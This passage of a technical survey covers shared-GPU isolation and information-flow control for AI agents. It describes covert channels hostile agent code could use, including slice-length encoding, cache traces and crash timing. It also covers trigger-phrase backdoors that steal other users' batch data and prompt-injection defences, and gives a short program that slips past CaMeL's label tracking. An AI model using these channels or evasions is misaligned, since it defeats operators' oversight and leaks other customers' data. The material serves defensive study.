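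In the timed formula from the discussion of noninterference, removing B's clock takes the times t out of B's observations but leaves the outputs o. A count of reorderings is an output, so if it changes when A's secret changes, B's observations still differ between the two runs. To restore the guarantee, the operator has to stop A's activity from affecting anything B can observe.

### What each arrangement leaves shared

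The evidence supports running hostile code on a whole GPU in a separate virtual machine, with its own memory controller and no NVLink connection to another customer. MIG still isolates programs much better than MPS, and may be enough for customers who accept that a neighbour could learn which model they run. But MIG can't be relied on to stop cooperating programs in different instances from communicating.

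The rates below are raw speeds from particular experiments, except the H100 figure, which is a capacity. The figures come from different hardware, so a lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a safer arrangement. In every arrangement except the last, customers may also share a host memory controller.

| Arrangement | What customers still share | Example of a measured leak |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | The whole GPU, in turns; the driver; the PCIe link | A neighbour's model, recognised from the length of its time slices |
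| MPS | Caches, memory bandwidth, scheduling hardware, media engines, memory clock, driver, PCIe link | Websites recognised from video decoding, 89% accuracy |
| MIG on an A100 or A30 | Last level of the address-translation cache, effects of memory barriers, PCIe link | 6,800 bits per second through the PCIe link of an A100 |
| MIG on an H100 or H200 | Effects of memory barriers, including those from GPU-kernel launches; PCIe link | About 1,570 bits per second through barriers on an H100 |
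| MIG on a GH200 | Page-migration counters and the driver | About 8,500 bits per second through the counters and 8,100 through the driver |
| Whole GPUs joined by NVLink | The link and its performance counters | About 70,600 bits per second, on older GPUs |
| Whole GPUs with no link, on one memory controller | The memory controller | 20 bits per second without errors |
| Whole GPUs with no link, on separate memory controllers | The rest of the server, such as its power supply and cooling | A 0.3-nanosecond change in memory reads, too small for the observer to use |

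## Taking turns without leaking through time

Many leaks between partitions arise because two customers use the same hardware at the same time. If customers take turns on the whole GPU, customer A's kernels can't slow customer B's down by competing for a cache or a memory controller. But B can still learn about A from when B's turns begin and end, and from the state A left the hardware in. NVIDIA's default time slicing leaks information in both ways.

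### What a time slice reveals

Kim and colleagues found that a slice on an NVIDIA RTX 3080 lasts at most about 2 ms and ends early if the program's GPU kernel finishes sooner. The length of A's slice therefore depends on A's work. To measure it, B launches a GPU kernel that runs an empty loop for 2.5 ms. The loop doesn't fit into one slice, so the GPU runs most of it, switches to A, then returns to B for the last 0.4 ms. B records the time before and after with an ordinary CUDA function that needs no administrator rights and has a resolution of 0.5 microseconds. If A used the GPU for 0.5 ms, B measures about 3.2 ms, made up of 2.5 ms for the loop, 0.5 ms for A and 0.2 ms of overhead. B repeats the measurement to record the lengths of A's successive slices.

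From these records, an attacker could recognise which of 20 image models a neighbour was training. The average F1 score was 94.40% across three generations of GPU (the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090), and the attack worked almost as well when the victim trained on images that the attacker had never used. With one to three other programs running on the RTX 4090, the average fell to 73.74%. The worst score, 50.16%, came when the attacker had prepared with one background program but three were running during the attack. The attacker always knew the list of candidates, and the victim was always training, so the scores don't apply to unfamiliar programs or to a model that answers requests.

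MPS doesn't fully prevent the attack. Graphics programs can't join an MPS server, so the GPU still switches between them and the programs that have joined. With MPS on, Kim and colleagues identified with 93.56% accuracy which of 200 websites a neighbour's browser was displaying.

An earlier attack, *Leaky DNN* (2020), also exploited the GPU's switching between programs to learn a model's structure during training. According to *Time Will Tell* (2024), the attacker launched extra GPU kernels to slow the victim down and collect more readings. The attack read the GPU's performance counters, which NVIDIA had restricted to administrators, so the attacker had to install an older driver. Kim and colleagues' attack doesn't need these counters.

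A cooperating sender could encode data in the length of each slice. If A can choose any length up to 2 ms and B can measure it to the nearest 0.5 microseconds, there are 4,000 distinguishable lengths, so one slice carries at most log₂ 4,000, or about 12 bits. If A and B alternate in slices of about 2 ms, A gets 250 slices per second, so the channel could carry about 3,000 bits per second. Sending a 256-bit key would take less than a tenth of a second. Noise would lower the rate, and shorter slices would raise it by giving A more turns. A fixed slice length carries no information, because it has only one possible value and log₂ 1 is 0.

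Kim and colleagues suggest enforcing equal slices, for instance by giving every customer the same number of replicas in Kubernetes, but they didn't test this. It would work only if each slice ran its full length even when the customer had nothing to run.

### What the caches remember

Equal turns don't erase the traces that A leaves in the caches. If B fills a cache before its turn ends and A then displaces s cache lines (the fixed-size blocks in which a cache stores data), B's next reading of the same data takes longer by

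s × (t_miss − t_hit),

where t_hit is the time to read a line from the cache and t_miss is the time to fetch it from memory. A sender can transmit the number s by touching that many lines.

*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) describes a one-bit version of this method as a mainstream covert channel on CPUs and GPUs. Kim and colleagues also cite an attack that recognised websites and recovered keystrokes from which parts of a GPU's cache the victim had displaced.

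Much of the detailed work on removing these traces concerns CPUs. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues studied CVA6, a simple processor core with a public design, in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022). Its data cache let a sender pass about 1.6 bits per turn, enough to send a 256-bit key in under 320 ms if two programs alternate every millisecond. Part of the branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which way a program will go next, passed about 4 bits per turn.

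### A switch that carries no information

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) adds defences against these channels to seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its memory isolation. For every piece of hardware that affects timing, the system either gives each domain its own part or resets the whole between turns. The following sequence for a switch from A to B draws on this design and on hardware by Wistoff and colleagues.

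| Step | What the system does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Interrupts A at a time fixed in advance | B learns how long A ran |
| 2. Drain | Accepts no new work from A and waits for unfinished memory operations | A's late operations disturb hardware that the system has already reset |
| 3. Save | Writes A's registers and modified cache data to memory | A loses its work |
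| 4. Reset | Returns everything that A and B share to a fixed state | B learns from the traces in caches and similar structures |
| 5. Pad | Waits until a fixed time after the interrupt | B learns how long steps 2 to 4 took |
| 6. Start | Begins B's turn on schedule, even if A was idle | B learns whether A had work to do |

Padding is necessary because a reset can create a new channel. The more cache lines A has modified, the longer it takes to write them to memory. When Wistoff and colleagues flushed CVA6's cache without padding, B could learn almost all of an 8-bit number by timing the gap between its turns, a larger leak than with no flush at all. The padded time also has to be measured from the interrupt, not from the start of the flush, because the state A leaves behind slows down the operating-system code that runs in between.

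The operating system can divide a large cache instead of resetting it, using cache colouring. This works because a page's physical address determines which part of the cache can hold it. If A and B receive pages of different "colours", they never compete for the same cache lines. A GPU driver would need the L2 cache's address mapping to do this.

Programs can also leak information through the operating system's code. Ge and colleagues gave two programs separate parts of the cache, but both still used the same copy of the seL4 kernel. The sender's choice of system calls changed which lines of kernel code were in the cache, and the receiver could read 395 bits per second from those changes. Giving each program its own copy of the kernel made the leak negligible. Containers on the same host also share one copy of NVIDIA's driver, which could leak in the same way.

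Interrupts are another channel. Ge and colleagues had a sender set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn, and the receiver detected the interruption. The solution was to hold back each domain's interrupts until its next turn. A GPU has a similar problem with copies, because a transfer that A starts just before its turn ends could still be running when B's begins. Step 2 must therefore include the copy engines.

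Ge and colleagues also let only one domain run at a time across all of a machine's processor cores, because domains on different cores could signal through the memory bus. Taking turns only on the GPU doesn't meet this condition, since A's CPU program can keep using main memory and the PCIe link while B has the GPU. The operator has to schedule the CPU cores together with the GPU or give each customer separate cores with their own path to memory.

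### Why clearing the known parts is not enough

Step 4 needs hardware support. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed an instruction for this, fence.t, a "temporal fence" that makes the timing of later work independent of what ran before. Wistoff and colleagues then compared several ways of building it. The results below, in thousandths of a bit per turn, are for one version of CVA6's data cache. A reading above the noise threshold indicates a leak.

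| Method | Measured leak | Noise threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,629 | 0.5 |
| Software overwrites the cache | 1,165 | 0.5 |
| Hardware clears the caches, address-translation caches and branch predictors | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Hardware also clears smaller parts that the researchers had identified | 248.4 | 10.0 |
| Hardware clears everything except what the program needs to continue | 21.9 | 27.8 |

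Overwriting the cache in software failed because CVA6 chooses which line to replace almost at random, so the operating system couldn't be sure of displacing all of A's data. Clearing the well-known parts left traces in places such as the circuit that makes this random choice. The researchers then cleared those places too, but a leak still appeared in some runs because the reset signal reached different parts of the core at slightly different times, so information could pass from an uncleared part into one already cleared.

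In the last method, the designers list only the state to keep, such as registers, and the hardware clears the rest by default. If they forget an item, a program breaks visibly, whereas forgetting an item on a list of state to clear would leave a silent leak. Across five structures and two cache designs, nine of the ten readings stayed within the noise threshold. The tenth was 13.5 thousandths of a bit against a threshold of 13.4, a difference that chance could easily explain.

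Faster processors complicate this division. An out-of-order core, which rearranges instructions to save time, keeps a table of where each of the program's values is stored. The table affects timing, so it has to be cleared, but clearing it would lose the values. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini's *fence.t.s* (2024) solved this on OpenC910, a commercial core with a public design, by having software copy the values to memory before the reset and reload them afterward. This required adding only one instruction to the hardware.

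| System | Length of padded switch or reset | Effect on programs | Leak found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 on an Intel Haswell processor | 58.8 microseconds | 0.1–5.5% slower with 10 ms turns | Yes, through the L2 cache |
| seL4 on an Arm Cortex-A9 | 62.5 microseconds | From 5.8% faster to 0.3% slower with 10 ms turns | None |
| CVA6 with fence.t | 22,000 cycles | About 2.1% at 1 GHz and 1,000 switches per second | None beyond the marginal reading above |
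| OpenC910 with fence.t.s | 15,000 cycles | 1.0% slower on average, switching every 10 million cycles | None in the three structures tested |

Some programs on the Arm processor became faster because a neighbour no longer evicted their cached data. CVA6 spends about 18,600 of its 22,000 cycles writing modified data to memory and only 16 on the reset itself, so clearing more parts adds almost no time. The researchers set the padding times to the longest they observed plus a margin, but a proof would need a guaranteed maximum.

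The Intel processor still leaked about 0.05 bits per turn. If two domains alternated every 10 ms, that would be 2.5 bits per second, and a 256-bit key would leak in less than two minutes. Ge and colleagues blamed the prefetcher, which predicts what data a program will need next. The operating system couldn't reset it. Turning it off reduced the leak to 0.006 bits per turn, still slightly above the noise threshold.

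GPUs are likely to have similar hidden parts. The GH200's page-migration counters are one known example. An operator can't confirm a complete reset by testing only the caches they know about, so the manufacturer would have to design the GPU to clear everything by default and state that it does.

### When a GPU kernel won't stop

Time protection begins with a timer that can stop a CPU program within microseconds. Stopping a GPU kernel is harder because the GPU may have to save the registers of many thousands of threads. Kim and colleagues' measurements show that NVIDIA's time slicing interrupts long GPU kernels, but NVIDIA hasn't fully disclosed how slices work, and the measured limit of about 2 ms isn't guaranteed. If A's GPU kernel runs even slightly into B's turn, the delay carries information.

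*TimeWall* (Amert, Tong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for cars and aircraft, where one component must not delay another. It assumes that work running on the GPU can't be interrupted, so it controls when that work may start. If a GPU kernel could take up to 3 ms, a program may not launch it during the last 3 ms of its turn, a period called the forbidden zone, and has to wait for its next turn.

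To test the method, Amert and colleagues ran one program that used the GPU at the start of each 16 ms turn, alongside a neighbour that submitted work near the end of its own turns. Without forbidden zones, the neighbour's late work delayed the first program. With them, the program ran as fast as it did beside a well-behaved neighbour. But in both protected cases it took 98–99 microseconds longer than it did with no neighbour, which is about the time the GPU needs to save one program's state and load another's. A program could therefore still detect whether its neighbour had used the GPU at all. To close this channel, the system would have to take the full switching time at every turn, even after an idle one.

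Finding the longest possible duration was difficult even for a familiar pedestrian-detection program. One of its copy operations took at most 77 microseconds on the GPU, but the CPU sometimes waited more than 5 milliseconds for it because NVIDIA's software library stalled. Amert and colleagues therefore added a timer that suspends the program if it is still trying to launch work when the forbidden zone begins.

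Forbidden zones waste little time if turns are much longer than the GPU kernels that run in them. A kernel that may take 0.4 ms needs a zone covering 80% of a 0.5 ms turn but only 2.5% of a 16 ms turn.

TimeWall isn't designed for hostile code. Each program must state how long its work may take and ask permission before launching it, which Amert and colleagues call "an unenforced programming convention". Agent code could skip the request and write straight to the GPU's command buffer, or launch a GPU kernel that never ends. An operator would need a trusted program outside the sandbox to make every launch, as Guardian's manager does, and a way to kill work that exceeds its time limit.

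Killing work takes time, so the padding has to cover the slowest kill. Killing work also destroys the GPU context, which is why Amert and colleagues wait for late work to finish. A tool call with its own context avoids this problem. The operator can give the call one long turn and destroy the context at the end, whether or not the code has finished. The GPU then never needs to save half-finished work, but other customers may wait a long time for their turns.

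### The price of a switch on a large GPU

Flushing a whole cache was expensive on the CPUs that Ge and colleagues tested. The direct and indirect costs came to about 0.5 ms on the Intel processor and 1.2 ms on the Arm one, which is why they divided the larger caches where they could. A data-centre GPU has much faster memory. At the H100's peak bandwidth of about 3.35 TB per second, writing back its entire 50 MB L2 cache would take

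50 MB ÷ 3.35 TB per second ≈ 15 microseconds.

If A's work has to continue later, the GPU must also save A's registers and scratch memory and load B's. Amert and colleagues counted 256 KB of registers and 128 KB of L1 cache per SM on an older NVIDIA GPU, the Titan V. If each of the H100's 132 SMs held the same amount, the GPU would need another 15 microseconds to save about 50 MB and 15 to load it, bringing the total to about 45 microseconds. The true figure will be higher, because transfers rarely reach peak speed and the estimate leaves out the time to stop the threads and clear the smaller structures. For the Titan V, the same method predicted a switch of about 103 microseconds, and the measured time was 98–99.

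Suppose the operator pads every switch to 0.5 ms, about ten times the estimate. With 2 ms turns, switching would take 20% of the GPU's time, and with 10 ms turns just under 5%. Each customer would also start with an empty cache, but refilling 50 MB takes only another 15 microseconds at peak speed.

Moving everything out of device memory is far slower. Assuming the link to the host carries 50 GB per second, copying A's 80 GB to main memory would take 1.6 seconds and loading B's would take another 1.6. The total of 3.2 seconds is roughly 70,000 times as long as the 45-microsecond switch, and turns would have to last about a minute to keep the overhead near 5%.

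The operator can avoid this by keeping both customers' data in device memory on separate pages, but each customer then has only about 40 GB. The 35 GB model from the earlier examples would fit, with little room for KV caches. Separation between the customers would also depend on the page tables and on memory that resists Rowhammer.

### Paying for idle turns

A fixed schedule has to leave the GPU idle during a customer's turn if that customer has no work. If customer B received customer A's unused time, B's faster progress would reveal that A was idle, and A could signal to B by alternately working and pausing.

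The loss may be small for agents. In the 31.6-minute coding session that Wang and colleagues recorded, the agent used the GPU for 44 seconds. If four such agents took equal turns, those 44 seconds of work would take 176 seconds, making the session about 7% longer. The GPU would still be idle more than 90% of the time, but it would serve four customers instead of one.

The same schedule would be very wasteful for a busy model server, which would get only a quarter of the GPU even while the three agents were idle. The operator can make the turns unequal, as long as it doesn't base their lengths on anyone's secrets. If the server had 70% of the time and each of the three agents had 10%, an agent's 44 seconds of GPU work would take 440 seconds, and its session would be about 21% longer.

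The operator can also fill the idle part of A's turn with A's other work. B's turns stay the same, so B learns nothing from it. Changing the schedule is riskier. If the operator gives A longer turns because A has been busy, B can infer A's recent activity from the change. A schedule that changes only with the number of paying customers reveals much less.

### Releasing results at set times

B can learn when A's tool call finishes even if only A's session receives the result. Suppose the result arrives after 17 seconds and A's agent immediately sends a new request to a model server that B also uses. B may notice the extra load and work out how long the call took.

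In seL4 with time padding, a message from one domain to another waits until the turn ends, so the recipient can't tell when during the turn the sender wrote it. A tool-call service could do the same by having the code put its result in a trusted queue outside the sandbox, which delivers it at the next scheduled time. Hunt and colleagues' Telekine similarly copies results back on a fixed schedule to hide their timing from the host.

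In the earlier example, releasing results on whole seconds under a 60-second limit allowed up to 5.9 bits per call. The table compares that interval with others, for calls whose finishing times are spread evenly:

| Interval between releases | Possible release times | Most information per call | Average extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 3,000 | 11.6 bits | 10 ms |
| 1 second | 60 | 5.9 bits | 0.5 seconds |
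| 10 seconds | 6 | 2.6 bits | 5 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 30 seconds |

Longer intervals reduce the leak slowly but increase the wait in proportion. Over 100 calls, even 10-second intervals allow up to 258 bits to leak, enough for a whole 256-bit key. An operator protecting keys therefore needs either a limit on the number of calls or a single release time for each call.

The queue could fix each call's release time without holding every result for a full minute. The agent would choose a 5-second or 60-second limit before the code starts, and the queue would deliver the result exactly when that limit expires. Short calculations would then wait no more than 5 seconds. An agent that has already read the secret could signal through its choice of limit, but with two options it can send at most one bit per call this way.

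Ge and colleagues also mention StopWatch, which runs three copies of a system and announces each event at the median of their three times, so a neighbour that slows one copy has little influence on the announced time. They call the performance penalty heavy, and on GPUs an operator would have to pay for three devices to do the work of one.

Failures have to follow the same timetable as results. If a program crashes after one second, the queue should hold the error message until the release time, and the GPU should stay reserved until the turn ends. Otherwise, hostile code could send information by choosing when to crash.

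## Controlling where data may flow

A queue that delivers results at set times controls when data leaves the sandbox, but not what the data contains or who receives it. An agent that has read a private file could still email it to a stranger. Information-flow control is meant to prevent this by attaching labels to data, carrying the labels through computation and blocking any flow that the policy forbids.

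Suppose customer A's agent reads a payroll file, writes a GPU program that calculates the average salary, runs it on the file and emails the result. The agent's model runs on a server that also handles customer B's requests. The payroll data passes through the model server, the generated program and the email tool, and labels work differently in each.

### How labels combine

A confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read something. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine such labels by keeping only the names that appear on every list. If Ana and Ben may read the payroll file, and Ben and Carla may read the bonus plan, a table made from both has the label

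{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}.

The check runs just before a tool sends anything out, and the email goes out only if every recipient is on the list. The agent can send this table to Ben but not to Ana or Carla.

An integrity label lists everyone who might have influenced a piece of data. When two pieces of data are combined, the label on the result includes every name from both. Once an agent has read a web page, anyone who can edit that page might have influenced what the agent does next, so a policy can forbid the agent from making payments after that point. This protects against prompt injection even when the model follows the injected instructions, because the check doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

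The label on a program's output has to account for everything that could have affected that output. If the labelling system can track each operation inside the program, it can label each value separately. Otherwise, it has to treat the output as depending on everything the program could read. The agent's GPU program can read the payroll file, so its whole output gets the payroll label, even if the program only prints "done".

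This coarse method needs no analysis of the code, so it suits a program the agent has just written. But it relies on the underlying isolation. If the program can also read what customer B left in scratch memory, its output can contain B's data under A's label, and the check will let it through to A.

Combining labels can only shorten the list of readers. To send the average salary to Carla, someone outside the sandbox has to deliberately remove the payroll label, which is called a permitted release. A trusted program could calculate the average so that hostile code can't return something else. Otherwise, the operator can limit the size of the answer, since a 32-bit number carries at most 32 bits of the file.

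### Tracking owners through GPU kernels

Coarse labels don't work for the model server. A single process handles every customer's prompts, so each answer would carry every customer's label and no customer could receive it. The server must track each customer's data separately.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, built such a system for two serving engines, vLLM and DistServe. To show why a server needs it, they first used a known flaw in older versions of vLLM to replace the function that gives the GPU the location of each user's KV cache. The replacement always returned the location of the first user's cache. When two users then introduced themselves to the model as Alice and Bob, both received a reply addressed to Alice. The attack worked with genuine GPU kernels by giving them the wrong arguments.

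GIFT assumes that an attacker may control the whole serving engine. It relies on the fact that the engine's CPU code mostly routes and schedules data without needing to read it. Each user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. The engine schedules and batches the encrypted tokens as usual. A separate program, the monitor, has sole control of the GPU and holds the keys. It decrypts the tokens on their way to the GPU and records who owns each region of device memory. It encrypts every result with its owner's key before the engine receives it, so if the engine sends a result to the wrong user, that user can't read it.

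The monitor must also know how each GPU kernel moves data between regions. An earlier system tracked this by adding instructions to the GPU kernels, which made programs run 2.5 to 5.7 times as long. Shi and colleagues instead work out a rule for each kernel in advance. For example, one kernel adds the same list of model parameters to every row of a table, where each row belongs to one user. Its rule has three parts:

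1. Confirm that the list belongs to the model and not to a user.
2. Look up the owner of each input row.
3. Record the same owner for the matching output row.

For 64 rows of 4,096 numbers, tracking every instruction would take about 1.8 million operations, while the rule takes 129. The monitor applies the rule on the CPU before launching the kernel, usually while the GPU is still busy with earlier work. It blocks any launch that would mix two users' data. It also blocks any read from memory that has no recorded owner, which keeps leftover data out of the results.

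| Version | Compared with | Largest loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT on A800 GPUs | The unmodified engine | 4.1% |
| GIFT-CC on an H100 | The unmodified engine, without confidential mode | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC, with a technique that drafts several tokens ahead | The same | 10.7% |
| GIFT-CC on an H100 | The unmodified engine, already in confidential mode | 2.4% |

GIFT-CC runs the monitor and the GPU under confidential computing, so the provider can't read the data either. Judging by the last row, most of its overhead comes from NVIDIA's confidential mode and relatively little from tracking.

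The monitor has about 5,600 lines of code, few enough to review carefully. But Shi and colleagues have not proved it correct, and the guarantee also depends on NVIDIA's driver (1.4 million lines) and a reduced version of Linux (about a million). The rules have stronger support. A developer manually describes how data moves through a GPU kernel and helps translate the kernel into C++. The tool KLEE then explores the translated program's possible paths to look for flows the developer missed, though a mistake in the translation could still hide one.

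GIFT can't handle the agent's payroll program because it needs this preparation. The monitor launches only GPU kernels that someone has registered with a rule, and its library covers 29 families of standard operations. Nobody can analyse a new kernel by hand in the middle of a tool call. When the source code isn't available, Shi and colleagues suggest inferring a rule from sample runs, but hostile code could behave harmlessly during those runs.

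Code that an agent has just written therefore has to run outside the model server, in its own GPU context, with a coarse label on everything it returns. GIFT is suited instead to generated GPU kernels that an operator installs to speed up a serving engine, because the operator can spend a day analysing each kernel before using it.

GIFT also does not cover side channels. The monitor would launch A's registered kernels even if B could learn about A's data from the kernels' effect on the L2 cache.

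### Keeping users apart inside a batch

Model servers batch several users' requests because a GPU runs one large calculation more efficiently than many small ones. When A's agent asks the model about the payroll file, B's request may be in the next row of the same batch. Normally the rows don't affect each other, but this depends on how the model is built.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who can alter a model's structure can make one user's row in a batch affect another's. The researchers added a few operations to a language model that activate when a prompt starts with a trigger phrase. One version copies another user's answer into the attacker's row, a second copies the attacker's answer into the other user's row, and a third makes the model repeat the victim's question.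 With the best choice of layer, the third version succeeded on 88–100% of test prompts, depending on the model. Attackers can't choose who else is in the batch, but they could get an altered model into use because many companies download models that strangers have converted or modified.

Their defence is a program that examines the model before anyone uses it. It gives every user in the batch a number and follows these numbers through each operation. Recording every user who influenced every value would take too much memory, so the checker keeps only the lowest and highest number:

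(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d)).

A value from user 3 has the label (3, 3), and one from user 7 has (7, 7). Their sum has the label (3, 7), and the two different numbers show that more than one user has influenced it. Later operations can't hide this, because a label's minimum can only fall and its maximum can only rise. If every output in user 3's row still has the label (3, 3), no other user's input can have affected that row. The checker proves this noninterference between users in a batch without running the model on real data.

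Küchler and colleagues applied the checker to 1,680 public model files. It proved 361 of them safe, found leaks in 269, and could not decide the other 1,050. It can decide only if the input sizes are fixed, it can identify which dimension of the data separates the users, and it has a rule for every operation in the model. Even the largest models it analysed took less than 30 minutes, and an operator has to check each model only once.

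The 269 leaks were apparently accidents rather than planted backdoors. They all came from dynamic quantization, which saves time by rounding numbers to one of 256 levels spread between the smallest and largest values present. In these models, that range is calculated across the whole batch. If everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, the levels are 1/255 apart, and a value of 0.5 becomes about 0.502. If B's request contains a 10, the levels are ten times as far apart, and A's 0.5 becomes about 0.510, so A's answer depends slightly on B's input. Küchler and colleagues think this may be difficult to exploit, but it still violates noninterference.

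Each proof applies only to the input sizes that the checker examined. A backdoor could activate at only one size, so the operator has to check every size the server accepts. The proof also doesn't cover timing, and it assumes that the software around the model assigns rows correctly and doesn't leak data through the KV cache.

### Labels around tool calls

The remaining step in the example is the email. An agent's model reads its whole conversation before choosing what to do, and no one can reliably tell which parts influenced the choice. *SPA* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to combine the labels of everything the model has read and check each tool call against the combined label. Once A's agent has read the payroll file, everything it writes has the payroll label.

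An agent that works this way soon becomes unable to do anything useful, because its label only gets more restrictive. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, delays this by keeping restricted data away from the model. When a tool returns such data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a request to send the contents to Ben, without reading them. If the next step depends on the contents, a second model without tools can read them and return an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. The answer's label includes its type, so a policy can allow a one-bit answer where it would block free text.

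Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 prompt injections, but none succeeded against that agent or FIDES when checks were on. The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

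| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging (Slack) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Some of these losses are unavoidable because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the same behavior a prompt injection exploits. Other losses came from the model confusing variable names. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

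FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy rather than noninterference. It stops an agent from copying secret data into a public place, but not from revealing the data through its decisions. If the agent emails Carla "hello" only when the average salary exceeds 50,000, the message contains no payroll data, but Carla learns something about the payroll. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool with public effects. They also place timing "outside the model".

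CaMeL, another system from 2025, does track decisions. A model writes a program to carry out the user's request, and CaMeL's interpreter labels the values as the program runs. If a program sends an email inside a branch that depends on the payroll, CaMeL blocks it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a way around this. Adapted to the payroll, it looks like this:

```
high = True
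skip = True
if average > 50000: skip = False
if skip: high = False
if high: send_email("carla", "hello")
```

If the average is above 50,000, the third line changes `skip` and gives it the payroll label. The fourth line then does nothing, so `high` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the average is lower, `skip` never receives the payroll label, the fourth line makes `high` false, and no email goes out. Carla learns whether the average is above 50,000, but CaMeL finds no secret label in either run because an interpreter can't label a change that didn't happen.

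Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close gaps like this. Its interpreter stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. They gave a machine-checked proof that a form of noninterference holds for every program in the language, including programs that ask a model to write more code and then run it. An agent can mark untrusted data as trusted, but the proof shows that this can't release anything secret.

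Like Sabelfeld and Myers's definition, the theorem allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes. Models answer at random, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of the possible results. If a program fails to finish with probability d₁ for one payroll and d₂ for another, the results that an observer sees can differ by a statistical distance of at most

(d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2.

If the program always finishes, the distance is zero, and the observer learns nothing from the results. If it fails 2% of the time with one payroll and 4% with the other, an observer who sees a single result can tell the payrolls apart only slightly better than by guessing.

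Hostile code can make d₁ zero and d₂ one, which leaks one bit per run. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL makes this worse, because an outer loop with no label tracking restarts a program after a failure. An attacker could use this loop to extract a 256-bit key in 256 attempts. Any operator who lets agents retry failed code has the same problem and needs to limit retries.

The theorem covers the final conversation and result but not how long the program took to produce them, so an agent written in LLMbda could still signal by working slowly.

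Garby and colleagues also compared how many of AgentDojo's banking tasks the two approaches could complete. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. Their own agent completed 75% with checks on, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are about 19 to 27 points. Their agent also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can mark data as trusted when it plans its work. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing its ability to mark data as trusted reduced its score from 75% to 62.5%. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much work strict checks would prevent elsewhere.

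To reduce the losses, *APPA* (2026) gives the agent an approved way to continue after a failed check, such as passing the data through a registered cleaning program. The guarantee then depends on that program removing everything it should.

### What a shared KV cache reveals

A model server can save time by keeping the KV cache of an earlier prompt. If a new prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the stored results for that part and starts answering sooner. If customers share one cache, one customer can send a text and find out from the response time whether another has recently sent it.

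B's request would have produced the same values that are in the cache, so B receives the same answer whether or not they are reused. Only the response time changes, so the leak comes from the timing rather than the cached values. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), researchers first demonstrated such an attack on a language-model server in 2024. PromptPeek, a 2025 attack, could recover whole prompts.

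*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that delaying the reply to B until it takes as long as it would have without the cache is not an effective defence, because the requests waiting behind B's still finish earlier. On an idle server with an NVIDIA L40S, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. B can therefore send the suspected text in the middle of a burst of its own short requests and time the other requests to tell whether the text was cached.

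Sun and Xiao tested this attack on a vLLM server while replaying traffic recorded from a real service. They scored the attacker by how often it answered "cached" when the text was in the cache, minus how often it answered "cached" when the text wasn't. A perfect attacker scores 1, and one who guesses scores 0. For texts of 256 tokens or more, an attacker making one attempt scored at least 0.98 with the server at up to half its capacity. At three-quarters of capacity, the score ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mostly because the server had already deleted the victim's text from the cache to make room.

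The attacker has to guess the text, including everything that comes before it in the prompt. For a payroll file, this would be difficult unless B already had a likely copy. Guessing is much easier when there are few possibilities. In one test, a victim's software looked up passages from Wikipedia to answer questions, and the attacker had to identify which of four passages the software had used. The attacker knew when the victim asked, and was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on a server at half capacity.

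To reduce the score to 0.1 on an idle server, random delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved by the cache, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds for every response. Sun and Xiao also proved that if no customer can detect whether a text was in the cache, no customer can benefit from text that others put there, because any noticeable benefit would reveal that the text was cached. A perfectly hidden shared cache could save the provider some work but couldn't make anyone's answers faster.

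The recommended remedy is a separate cache for each security domain. The server finds stored text by a key calculated from that text. Adding a different secret number, called a salt, for each domain gives the same text a different key in each one, so B's copy of the payroll never matches A's. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request. Many providers separate caches by account, but one account may serve many people or agents, so the salt has to come from software that can distinguish the domains.

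*Mirage* (2026) points out that separate caches prevent customers from reusing each other's processing of text they have in common. On the L40S, processing a shared introduction for the first time would take about 68 milliseconds per customer for 1,024 tokens, and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096 tokens. Later requests from the same customer could still reuse the result.

Salts stop B from recognising A's text, but B can still notice A's activity because both customers' requests wait in the same queue. Sun and Xiao's guarantee for salts assumes that the length of A's answers and the timing of A's requests don't depend on the secret. Hostile agent code can deliberately break this assumption. To stop that, the operator has to give A and B fixed shares of the server's time or separate servers.

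### Where labels need help from the hardware

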